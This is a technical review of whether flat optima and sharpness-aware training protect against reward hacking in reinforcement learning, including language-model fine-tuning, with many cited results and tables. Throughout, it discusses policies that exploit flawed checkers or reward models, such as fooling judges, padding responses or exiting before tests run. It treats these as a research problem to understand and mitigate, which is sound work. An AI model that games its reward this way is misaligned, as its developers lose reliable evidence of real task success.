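A pass/fail reward can also leave evolution strategies, another training method, with no advantage to learn from. Cho and Han's *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* gives a formula for how often this happens, based on the model's starting accuracy, the batch size and how often paired networks are right on the same questions.

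### The baseline can change where training ends

Subtracting a baseline changes the noise in the gradient but not its mean. In the two-response example with s = 0.01, a baseline of 0.995 removes the noise because both responses then produce the same update. An honest answer's reward is 0.495 below this baseline, so each time the policy gives one, the update makes honest answers slightly less likely and moves the policy towards the exploit without sampling it. No developer would choose this baseline without already knowing the exploit's reward, but the example shows how much the choice of baseline can matter.

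In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested whether baselines matter beyond their effect on the amount of noise. The gradient's variance is quadratic in the baseline, so baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value give equally noisy gradients. They used a problem with three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that chose them about 0.6%, 12% and 88% of the time. They trained with natural policy gradient, which, for policies like this one, divides each update by the probability of the sampled action.

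All 15 runs ended at the best action when the baseline was 0.5 above the minimum-variance value. With the baseline 0.5 below that value, some runs settled on an action with a reward of 0.7, even though the gradients were equally noisy, and some also settled there with the minimum-variance baseline itself. When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so almost any action the policy samples becomes more likely. The policy then samples that action more often, which reinforces it further. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour.

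They found the same pattern in a 10 by 10 gridworld with four rooms and goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With a low enough baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that never reached any goal in time.

The runs that settled on the action worth 0.7 stayed there because they had almost stopped sampling the action worth 1. All the runs shared one reward landscape, so the shape of its basins can't explain why the baseline changed the outcome. If the action worth 1 were an exploit and the action worth 0.7 were the intended behaviour, the runs that settled on 0.7 would look like a success for safety, but the cause would still be the lack of sampling.

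The strongest versions of these results apply to natural policy gradient. Mei and colleagues prove that when it learns from sampled actions, it can settle permanently on a worse action, and so can a version that rescales every gradient to the same length. Ordinary policy gradient converges in probability to the best action, assuming one weight per action and rewards without noise, but Chung and colleagues found that it could still stay near a worse policy for a long time. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later showed that using the policy's average reward as the baseline makes natural policy gradient converge to the best policy. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, and the variance remains unbounded.

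With a hackable reward, "best" in these theorems means the highest proxy return, which the exploit may achieve. If it does, the methods with the strongest convergence guarantees are the most certain to reach the exploit eventually.

### When a flat landscape means a weak signal

In RLHF, the landscape can be flat because the reward model gives similar rewards to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance across responses sampled from the policy. This is a different quantity from the variance of the gradient.

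Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount:

time ≥ constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Reducing the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. Low reward variance shrinks the gradient, and the proof shows that it also shrinks the higher derivatives, so the gradient can't grow back quickly during training. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. The bound applies to both the proxy reward and the true reward, so this kind of flatness slows real improvement as well as reward hacking.

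Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a high-quality reward model in place of the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of data. They made a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. Accuracy is the share of response pairs from the policy being trained that a reward model ranks correctly, so the sixth model's accuracy is perfect. The table shows two of the five trained models, the sixth model and the true reward.

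| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained only on pairs from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 59% |
| Squeezed version of the true reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy correlated at −0.28 with the rise in the true reward. These figures come from at most seven reward functions, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and flat, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general.

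Accuracy mattered more with longer training. When training used a proxy reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. In further experiments with public reward models, the one with the highest reward variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

A researcher who finds a policy in a flat region therefore needs to know why the region is flat. In the two-response example, the reward variance is 0.25 × s(1 − s), which is about 0.0025 for both the nearly honest policy and the nearly pure exploit policy. The noise is also small at both ends, so it can do little to move the policy to a different region.

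### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

Studies of weight changes in language models give some indirect support to the idea that reinforcement learning moves in flat directions. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that training changed only a small part of the network, sometimes as little as 5% of the weights, with all seven algorithms studied. Runs with different random seeds, datasets or algorithms also tended to change many of the same weights.

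Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the measurement with a more careful test for whether a weight had changed. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses. Much of this sparsity comes from rounding, because the models store weights in a 16-bit format that can't record very small changes. Most of it vanished when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate.

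Zhu and colleagues found a more durable pattern in where the weight changes occur. Reinforcement learning tends to avoid what they call principal weights, the largest entries left after reducing each weight matrix to its few strongest components. It also hardly alters those components, while supervised fine-tuning changes them much more. When they scrambled the weights of particular layers without changing the network's function, the overlap with the weight changes in an unscrambled run fell to chance in those layers only. The location of the changes therefore depends on the structure of the starting model.

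Zhu and colleagues explain this by a limit on how far each step can change the policy's outputs, measured by KL divergence. Under this limit, a step can move the weights far in directions that barely affect the outputs, but only a short way in directions that affect them strongly. They argue that this steers training into low-curvature directions. When they allowed only principal weights to change, training went worse than with any other choice of weights they tried.

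However, they didn't measure curvature, because that would have taken too much computation on models that write long chains of reasoning. They used principal weights as a stand-in, relying on earlier work in which disturbing those weights badly damaged reasoning. The curvature in their KL argument also describes how fast the outputs change, not how fast the return falls. And they propose the limit on each step as the cause, rather than noise that favours flat regions.

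Even if the explanation is right, it may not help to separate exploits from intended behaviour. Zhu and colleagues found that training changed largely the same parts of the network across datasets and training recipes. A run that learns to exploit its checker might therefore change much the same parts as one that learns to solve the task, though Zhu and colleagues didn't compare two such runs.

Other studies describe the structure of the updates. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that the changes in almost every linear layer have a single dominant direction on the output side but are more complicated on the input side. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) cites a possible reason, which is that training on a policy's own samples is biased towards solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model. A solution can be close to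 the starting model without being flat, and an exploit that the model already produces sometimes may be very close to it.

There is also some evidence that the form of the update matters in ways sampling noise doesn't explain. LoRA trains small added matrices in place of the full weights, and their rank limits how complex the change can be. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that LoRA performed steadily under GRPO at low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ones. Larger batches and larger groups should both reduce sampling noise, but neither prevented the collapse within the ranges tested.

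### Noise in the weights

Evolution strategies put the noise into the weights directly, so here the preference for flat regions is part of the objective. If each weight receives random noise with standard deviation σ, the average return of the perturbed networks is

average return ≈ return + (σ²/2) × total curvature

where the total curvature is the sum of the curvatures along all the weights and is negative at a peak. Flatness can therefore outweigh a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues used σ = 0.001 in some of their runs on a 7-billion-parameter model. At that setting, an exploit that earns 0.2 more than the intended policy loses its advantage if its total curvature is more negative by 400,000, which is only about 0.00006 per weight. Whether real exploits are sharper by that much is the question in premise 3.

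It is less clear that evolution strategies reach different basins in practice. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, using evolution strategies in one set of runs and GRPO in the other. Accuracy was similar, but evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far, in a nearly perpendicular direction. Most of that distance was random drift. Hoy and colleagues derive a formula for a pure random walk:

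squared distance ≈ (learning rate)² × number of weights × number of steps / population size

With their settings and 4 billion weights, this gives a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after all four. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00.

Hoy and colleagues tested networks at points on the straight line between the two solutions and found no significant drop in accuracy. This suggests that both solutions lie in the same basin, and so that a method that explicitly favours wide regions didn't find a wider basin separate from GRPO's. None of the tasks was set up to offer an exploit, and the result might differ where one exists.

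Drifting that far may make a model worse at other tasks. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also found that models lost earlier skills, and attributed this to the size of the weight changes. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that this finding comes from one model, one training task and one test of forgetting, and that nobody has shown that distance in weight space predicts forgetting in general.

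The main evidence for the claim that evolution strategies resist exploits is the experiment with short answers. Qiu and colleagues ran each setting only four times, and GRPO produced nonsense strings only with KL penalties of 0 and 0.01. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the response and the shortest correct answer, so for the prompt "Name one primary color", any three-character string scored as well as "Red". Because the exploit could never earn more than the best correct answer, the experiment doesn't test whether flatness can outweigh a higher reward.

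How the perturbed networks were scored may also explain part of the result. Each network always output its most probable next token, while GRPO samples tokens at random. If a nonsensical token has a 1% chance at some point in a response, GRPO will sample it about once in every 100 attempts, but evolution strategies will produce it only if the weight noise makes it the most probable token.

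## Do flatter policies behave better in reinforcement learning?

Even if policy-gradient noise doesn't reliably favour flat regions, developers can add a preference for them, for example by training with SAM. Several groups have tried this or have measured how flat ordinary policies are, mostly using simulated robots, games and maths problems. None of them set out to study reward hacking.

### From changed weights to changed actions

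The most direct study is Lee and Yoon (2025), *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if small changes to a policy's weights don't reduce its return much, small changes to its actions won't either. A robot's action is a set of motor commands, which a worn motor or a gust of wind could change.

They call a setting of the weights an E-flat reward maximum if the return stays exactly the same under every weight change of length E or less, and falls under some larger change. They call a policy Δ-action robust if the return stays exactly the same when every action shifts by up to Δ, and falls under some larger shift. The proof assumes that the network computes a mean action for each state and then adds random noise of a fixed size. It has four steps:

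1. Change the weights by ε. The mean action then shifts by about Jε, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) says how fast the mean action changes with each weight.
2. Because the noise has a fixed size, this has the same effect as keeping the old weights and adding Jε to each action.
3. At an E-flat maximum, the return is the same for every ε of length up to E.
4. So the return is also the same under the matching action shifts, which have a length of at most about ‖J‖ × E.

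The proof covers only action shifts that some change in the weights could produce. Suppose a policy has one weight w and its mean action is w × s, where the state s alternates between 1 and −1. Raising w by 0.1 shifts the action by 0.1 in one state and by −0.1 in the other. No change to w raises both actions by 0.1, so flatness in w can't show that such a shift is harmless. Therefore, Lee and Yoon's formula, Δ ≤ ‖J‖ × E, gives an upper limit on robustness, not a guaranteed minimum.

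The formula also depends on how strongly the weights affect the actions. If J is close to zero, the theorem covers almost no action shifts, even for an extremely flat policy. The definition of flatness is so strict that a return of 1 − w² has no E-flat maximum for any positive E, because any move away from w = 0 lowers the return slightly. The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem.

### Simulated robots trained with SAM

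Lee and Yoon first trained agents to cross a plane to a goal. The shortest route ran through a narrow gap between two obstacles. Agents trained with ordinary PPO tended to go through the gap, close to the obstacles, while those trained with PPO and SAM took a wider route that left room for error.

They then trained three simulated robots with and without SAM, keeping the other settings the same. They used five random seeds and averaged 100 test runs for each evaluation. The table shows the share of its return that each policy lost under four kinds of change. A minus sign means a gain.

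| Change | HalfCheetah, PPO | HalfCheetah, SAM | Hopper, PPO | Hopper, SAM | Walker2d, PPO | Walker2d, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in actions | 69% | 24% | 54% | 39% | 88% | 60% |
| Torso 20% heavier | 20% | 5% | 52% | 0% | 84% | −2% |
| Friction 12% lower | −1% | 0% | 49% | 22% | 5% | −1% |
| Random noise in rewards during training | 23% | 8% | 7% | 4% | 54% | 17% |

The policies trained with SAM were also flatter. The largest curvature fell from about 15,200 to 276 on HalfCheetah, from 131 to 81 on Hopper and from 7,240 to 272 on Walker2d.

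This is good evidence that SAM makes these robots more robust, but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason. Sharpness fell by a factor of 55 for HalfCheetah and only 1.6 for Hopper, yet Hopper benefited more from SAM when the torso was heavier. SAM also raised the return in the unchanged simulator, by 37% for HalfCheetah in the action-noise comparison, so it did more than flatten the region around a similar policy. Under action noise, the return for HalfCheetah and Hopper fell about as much with RARL, a method that trains the robot against an adversary, as with SAM. Lee and Yoon report no sharpness figures for RARL.

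They also tried SAM with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. The results under action noise were similar to those with PPO. But the published TRPO baselines for mass and friction are identical to the PPO baselines, so those figures shouldn't count as separate confirmation until someone has checked them.

The test with noisy rewards is less like reward hacking than it may seem, because the noise had a mean of zero. Such noise averages out over many steps, so the best policy under the noisy reward is also the best under the clean one. A hackable reward is wrong in the same direction every time, so averaging doesn't correct it.

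*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) also uses SAM, to train on corrupted recordings. *SHAPO* (2026) uses a sharpness-aware objective to make exploration safer, and relates this objective to caution about what the agent doesn't yet know. Both methods are meant to keep the agent performing well on the given objective when something goes wrong.

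### Cliffs and noisy neighbourhoods

Some older studies mapped the return around ordinary policies without trying to make them flatter. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) did this for PPO agents in 27 standard environments, from balancing a pole to Atari games. They moved the trained weights in random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, and measured the return at each point. Environments that people consider easy tended to have wide, smooth peaks.

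However, games with rare rewards often had large flat regions, where small changes to the weights did not change the score. In Private Eye, a wide region of zero reward surrounded the agent's solution, and a much better policy was far away. A useless policy can therefore have a completely flat return if the agent never finds a reward.

Moving the weights in random directions also missed some of the steepest drops in return. When Sullivan and colleagues moved them along the policy gradient instead, the return sometimes held steady or rose for a short distance and then collapsed. They counted a drop as a cliff if the return fell by at least half within a short fixed distance and the fall was also at least a quarter of the full range of returns seen in that environment. They found occasional cliffs in almost every environment.

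To find out whether cliffs affect training, researchers restarted training from 12 saved policies next to cliffs and 12 that were not, using PPO and A2C, an older policy-gradient method that doesn't clip its updates. A2C's average reward fell next to cliffs in all eight combinations of settings, by 0.3% to 8.5%, and rose elsewhere in seven of them. PPO's average reward never changed by more than 0.4%, whether or not it started next to a cliff.

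This doesn't show that PPO finds flatter policies, since both methods started from the same policies. PPO may simply have changed the policy less, which would also explain why it gained less than A2C away from the cliffs. Sullivan and colleagues didn't identify which part of PPO caused the difference, and they chose some badly tuned settings so that the updates would reach the cliffs.

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found that popular algorithms in simulated control tasks pass through regions where a single training update can lead to a wide range of returns. They also found simple paths through parameter space from policies in these regions to more stable ones. This counts against premise 1, because more stable policies were within reach and ordinary training had not settled on them.

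Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, built on this work. They started from a trained policy, applied one update from each of many minibatches, and measured the spread of the resulting returns. They also changed PPO so that its value network predicts a distribution of returns, and lowered the advantages where that distribution had heavy tails, meaning extreme outcomes were unusually common. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after one update.

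| Robot | PPO | Rejecting risky updates, based on Rahn's method | Penalty on heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty cut the spread by about 75% for Hopper and Walker2D, with similar final returns. For HalfCheetah, plain PPO had the smallest spread, and adding the penalty increased it by 56%. So policies with similar returns can have very different neighbourhoods, and a method that reduces the spread for one robot can increase it for another.

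PPO's policies also seem to sit in narrower neighbourhoods than those trained with evolution strategies. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) made 64 perturbed copies of each policy and recorded how large the perturbation had to be before half of them failed the task. The typical size was 2.2 to 5.7 times as large for evolution strategies as for PPO, depending on the thresholds. In the 2017 walking experiment, policy-gradient training also produced the less robust networks.

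All these studies measure how the return changes over some distance, which is safer than using curvature at a point. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang et al., 2023) describes control problems in which the return isn't smooth at any scale. Curvature may not exist there, and an estimate of it would depend heavily on the size of the perturbation used to compute it.

### Entropy bonuses

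Developers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions random. Some researchers think this leads to flatter and more robust solutions. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) tested how the bonus affects the optimization landscape in a 5 by 5 gridworld with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. The gradient was calculated exactly, so it contained no sampling noise.

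About 25% of the runs still ended at the worse reward. Ahmed and colleagues examined the policy those runs reached by moving its weights equal distances in opposite directions. The difference between the two returns gives the slope, and their average compared with the starting return gives the curvature. The slope was negligible and the curvature was slightly negative in every direction they tried, so the worse policy was in a very flat region. The better policy was also in a flat region, and a sharp valley of poor policies separated the two.

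With an entropy bonus that faded during training, no runs ended at the worse reward. The flatness of the worse solution had trapped the agent, and the bonus made that solution less flat by creating many directions in which the objective improved. Ahmed and colleagues also found that more random policies smoothed the landscape for some simulated robots but not all.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, measured robustness directly. They trained 50 PPO policies to control two chaotic systems, ten at each of five entropy levels. The entropy bonus faded to zero over the first quarter of training, so every policy finished on the same objective. They then added noise to what the policies observed. More entropy early in training made the policies more robust up to a point. Beyond that point, robustness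 kept improving in one system (the Lorenz equations) but got worse in the other (the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation).

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues measured the trace of the Fisher information rather than the curvature of the return. The trace measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Less robust policies tended to have very high values more often. But the trace, like the curvature in Zhu and colleagues' argument, doesn't show how fast the return falls.

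### SAM for language models

In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) apply SAM to language models trained on verifiable rewards. They call this the first use of SAM after pretraining, although *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) had already combined GRPO with ideas about sharpness. They aim to keep the model's answers varied. Policy gradients favour passing answers that are already common, so rarer correct ones can disappear. When that happens, the model does better than the original with one attempt at a problem but can do worse with hundreds.

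At regular intervals, such as every tenth step, Flat-RLVR moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the training loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The other steps are ordinary GRPO. Kim and colleagues also vary the distance with the prompt's difficulty and leave out the KL penalty.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 7,500 maths problems and tested them on five sets of competition-style questions. They repeated this with two variants of GRPO (DAPO and CISPO) and also tried a 3-billion-parameter model and a coding model. Pass@1 is the average success rate with one attempt, and Pass@256 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from three seeds.

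| Model and method | Pass@1, ordinary | Pass@1, with SAM | Pass@256, ordinary | Pass@256, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 15.6% | 15.2% | 64.8 ± 3.7% | 67.3 ± 3.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO | 16.3% | 16.3% | 65.2 ± 5.8% | 68.6 ± 0.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, CISPO | 15.7% | 15.6% | 65.5 ± 2.6% | 68.5 ± 3.0% |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 6.5% | 6.5% | 48.4 ± 0.4% | 50.4 ± 2.9% |
| Qwen 3B, GRPO | 18.5% | 18.2% | 59.4 ± 0.7% | 61.4 ± 1.6% |
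| Qwen Coder 1.5B, GRPO | 56.7% | 54.5% | 85.6 ± 0.9% | 89.6 ± 1.6% |

Pass@256 was higher with SAM in every comparison, but the intervals overlap in all the maths comparisons. The clearest gain was in coding, where SAM also lowered Pass@1 by 2.2 percentage points. In maths, the Qwen 1.5B model trained with ordinary GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the original model could solve, compared with 2.8% for the model trained with SAM.

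Kim and colleagues report that small random weight changes raised the loss by an average of 0.060 in the model trained with SAM and 0.443 in the one trained without it. They computed both figures from the GRPO loss on a fixed batch of stored responses, so the figures don't measure how far either model's success rate would fall if its weights changed.

The theory behind the method is also conditional. It splits each SAM update into the ordinary update, a correction for flatness and a remainder, and shows that common correct answers pull ahead of rare ones more slowly if the correction outweighs the remainder over training. Within the theory's approximation, that condition is equivalent to the conclusion, so the support has to come from experiments. The gap did grow more slowly with SAM when it was tracked in training.

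The earlier example of a policy choosing among an honest answer, an exploit and a failing answer shows that the effect can be in either direction. The honest answer and the exploit both pass, and the honest answer is again three times as likely as the exploit. The table shows how fast the honest answer's lead grows, measured as the change in the log of the ratio of its probability to the exploit's, per unit of step size. The SAM column uses a perturbation of length 0.5.

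| Honest | Exploit | Failing | Ordinary policy gradient | With SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 80% | 0.08 | 0.044 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.092 |

SAM slows the growth of the honest answer's lead over the exploit when most responses fail and speeds it up when most pass. If the exploit were more common than the honest answer, the same numbers would apply to the exploit's lead.

Kim and colleagues count a response as correct if it earns a reward of 1 from the checker, so their method treats a rare, clever proof the same as a rare exploit of a flaw in the checker. Preserving rare passing answers could help if most of the common ones are exploits, since valid answers would be less likely to disappear. If valid answers are common, it could preserve exploits that ordinary training would have made rarer.

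### Robustness of the supplied reward

Lee and Yoon's proof holds for any reward function. If the reward is a proxy, the proof shows that the proxy return is robust to certain changes to the actions, but it does not cover the true reward. SAM has the same limitation, because it maximises the worst return among neighbouring policies, calculated from the reward the developers supplied. A flat policy that exploits the proxy keeps exploiting it when conditions change.

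SAM can even select an exploit that ordinary training would reject. Suppose that in a version of Lee and Yoon's navigation task, the agent can reach the goal only through the narrow gap and gets a reward of 1 for doing so. A faulty sensor also gives a reward of 0.9 to any agent that parks in a wide open area near the start. The reward gap between parking and reaching the goal is −0.1, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the goal. But if the worst policy near the goal-reaching one hits an obstacle 40% of the time and gets no reward when it does, its return is only 0.6. The worst policy near the parking one still gets 0.9, so SAM favours parking.

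Policies in a flat region of the proxy return can also behave very differently. In the cleaning example of Skalse and colleagues, the proxy counts only the attic. Suppose some of the robot's weights affect only whether it cleans the kitchen and the bedroom. Changing those weights leaves the proxy return at 1, but the true return can range from 1 to 3. The proxy return is flat in those directions because it leaves out two of the three rooms the designers wanted cleaned. Measuring its flatness more accurately wouldn't reveal the difference in true return.

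Even when the reward is correct, a better policy needn't be a simpler one, as the gridworld of Elliott and colleagues showed.

Flatness could still protect against exploits that depend on fine details. A simulated robot might gain speed from a physics engine glitch that appears only when its foot lands at an exact angle. Small changes to the weights would remove the extra reward, so SAM would penalise the policy. Single-rule exploits, such as exiting before the tests run, may survive such changes. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) instead flattens the reward model for image generators, which changes the reward signal that the policy follows. Flatness of the policy itself would help only if exploits lost their proxy reward more easily than intended behaviour does, or if flatness made the proxy more accurate, as an extension of Lee and Yoon's result suggests.

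## Do reward-hacking policies sit at sharper optima?

The best case for a yes is the extension of Lee and Yoon's theorem in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues. The machine-learning conference ICML, which accepted the paper in 2026, lists it under a bolder title, *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often means climbing a sharp peak in the proxy reward. They train language models with gradient regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for steepness from the return:

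objective = proxy return − γ × (length of the policy gradient)²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments, the penalty reduced reward hacking, usually by more than a KL penalty did. That is useful whatever the reason, but the reason matters for premise 3. The penalty could work because exploits sit at sharp optima, or for some other reason.

### From a flat optimum to an accurate proxy

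The penalty on gradient length favours flat regions, because moving the weights a distance d changes the return by at most d times the length of the longest gradient along the way. Like the implicit gradient regularisation of ordinary training, the penalty is zero at an exact optimum, so it affects training only on the way there or while sampling noise keeps the weights moving.

The next step connects flatness to the proxy rewards of individual actions. Ackermann and colleagues keep Lee and Yoon's assumption of a mean action plus random noise of a fixed size, but they let the return fall by up to F when the weights move a small distance, which corresponds to shifting the action by up to D. The slope of the proxy reward at the mean action is then at most

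G = F/D + βD/2 + β × average size of the noise

where β limits how fast that slope can change from one action to the next. As in Lee and Yoon's theorem, the formula for D gives only an upper limit, so it can make an optimum seem more robust than it is.

Two actions form a sharp pair if they are within δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Ackermann and colleagues prove that in any sharp pair, at least one action is farther than r = (K/δ − G)/β from the mean. A policy with little noise rarely takes actions that far from it. The table uses invented numbers for a one-dimensional action: noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, D = 0.1, β = 2, and δ = K = 0.1.

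| Largest fall in return, F | Limit on slope, G | Distance r | Upper limit on the chance of a sharp pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 2.26 | none | none |

The last step assumes that the true reward is smooth, changing by at most M per unit of distance. Two actions within δ of each other then differ in true reward by at most Mδ, so a larger jump in the proxy must be a mistake. For a reward model trained on human comparisons, the mistake adds to its loss:

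excess loss ≥ 2 × (σ(K) − σ(Mδ))² × probability of a sharp pair

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. If K is 2 and Mδ is 0.5, the reward model assigns a probability of at least 88% to pairs where the correct probability is at most 62%. If a tenth of the pairs have this error, they add at least 0.013 to the loss.

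The theory shows that the proxy is wrong where it has a sharp peak. Premise 3 needs the converse, that the proxy has a sharp peak where it is wrong, which doesn't follow. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for every extra word. A policy that pads each summary with 300 words gains 3 points, and if readers dislike padding, this is reward hacking. But every ten words add only 0.1, so the proxy reward rises gradually as the policy adds padding. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only the errors that come from overly sharp peaks.

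### Assumptions that language models may not meet

| Assumption in the theory | Difficulty for language models |
|---|---|
| Actions are continuous, with a distance between them | Responses are strings of tokens, with no agreed distance between them |
| The policy adds noise of a fixed size, and the weights can shift the mean action in any direction | A model can put nearly all its probability on one response |
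| The proxy reward changes smoothly with the action | A small change in formatting can make a judge's score jump |
| The true reward differs little between nearby actions | One changed digit can make a right answer wrong |

Ackermann and colleagues discuss the problem of distance and suggest measuring it by meaning, for example with the model's own internal representations. A wrong answer with strange formatting is then close to the same wrong answer without it, so a big difference in their scores would be an error. This works well for odd strings that fool a judge, but less well for mathematics, where "the answer is 41" and "the answer is 42" may be close in meaning even though an accurate checker has to score them differently. Ackermann and colleagues concede that the true reward in reasoning tasks may not be smooth.

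The assumption of fixed noise also matters a lot, because a robot whose noise never shrinks keeps trying actions on either side of its mean and gets the low rewards next to a narrow peak. A language model, however, can put almost all its probability on one exact string and stop sampling the alternatives.

Suppose a 20-token string fools a judge and loses its reward if any token changes. If the model gives the correct token log-odds of 10 at each step, it produces the string 99.91% of the time. A change to the weights that lowers these log-odds to 9 reduces this to 99.75%. The policy is therefore flat even though its reward is very sensitive to changes in the response. Without the assumption of fixed noise, sharpness in the reward need not produce sharpness in parameter space.

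### Sharpness along a training run

Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness directly in only one experiment, in which they trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model, which they call the gold model, stood in for human preferences. It labelled the comparisons used to train the proxy reward model and supplied the true reward, so they could check the proxy's accuracy throughout training.

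At each checkpoint they tried 32 random changes to the weights and recorded the largest fall in proxy return. They also sampled pairs of summaries from the policy and calculated the proxy's loss on them, using the gold model's preferences as the correct labels. Every 200 steps they reset the reference model in the KL penalty to the current policy.

After each reset, the gradient grew while the proxy reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, sharpness and the proxy's loss fell together. The theory predicts this pattern. Within one run, the proxy was less accurate when the policy was sharper, which is the closest thing to direct support for premise 3.

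But the gradient also measures how much there is left to climb. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for a single prompt

length of gradient ≤ 6 × response length × sensitivity × (standard deviation of reward)^(2/3)

where sensitivity is how strongly the weights affect the model's scores for each token. The limit depends on the spread of rewards among the policy's responses, whether their average is high or low. A policy that always fools its checker, even in a hundred different ways, therefore has as short a gradient as one that always solves the task.

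The proxy's loss can fall for a similar reason. If the proxy scores the worse summary 3 points above the better one, its loss on that pair is 3.05. If the two summaries become more alike and the gap shrinks to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.74, though the ranking is still wrong. The gradient, the sharpness and the loss could therefore all fall because the policy's summaries had become more similar. Ackermann and colleagues' plots show the loss, not the share of pairs that the proxy ranked correctly, so they don't rule this out.

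The sharpness measure uses only 32 directions in a space with a billion dimensions, and Sullivan and colleagues found that random directions missed some of the steepest drops in return. The measure also mixes slope with curvature, because on a slope some of the 32 changes will lead downhill even if the surface isn't curved.

A bigger problem for premise 3 is that the checkpoints come from one run. They differ in training time and reward, and they don't include an exploit policy and an intended policy with similar returns.

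### Why reference resets help

Resetting the reference model was an existing technique, and Ackermann and colleagues think flatness explains why it works. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the dataset's own.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
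| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points for three models and made almost no difference for the fourth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

A simpler explanation would be that resets weaken the KL penalty. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward / penalty strength). If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, k rounds multiply the original probability by exp(k × reward / penalty strength). In theory, k rounds with resets therefore lead to the same policy as one round with the penalty divided by k.

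Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Pythia 1B. No fixed penalty strength did as well as resets, and lowering the strength in stages helped noticeably but also fell short. They also compared a run with resets to one with a fixed reference and a fifth of the penalty strength. The two runs reached similar proxy rewards at the point where the theory predicts they should match, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. So two runs with about the same proxy reward can differ in how much they reward hack, and the path that training takes seems to matter.

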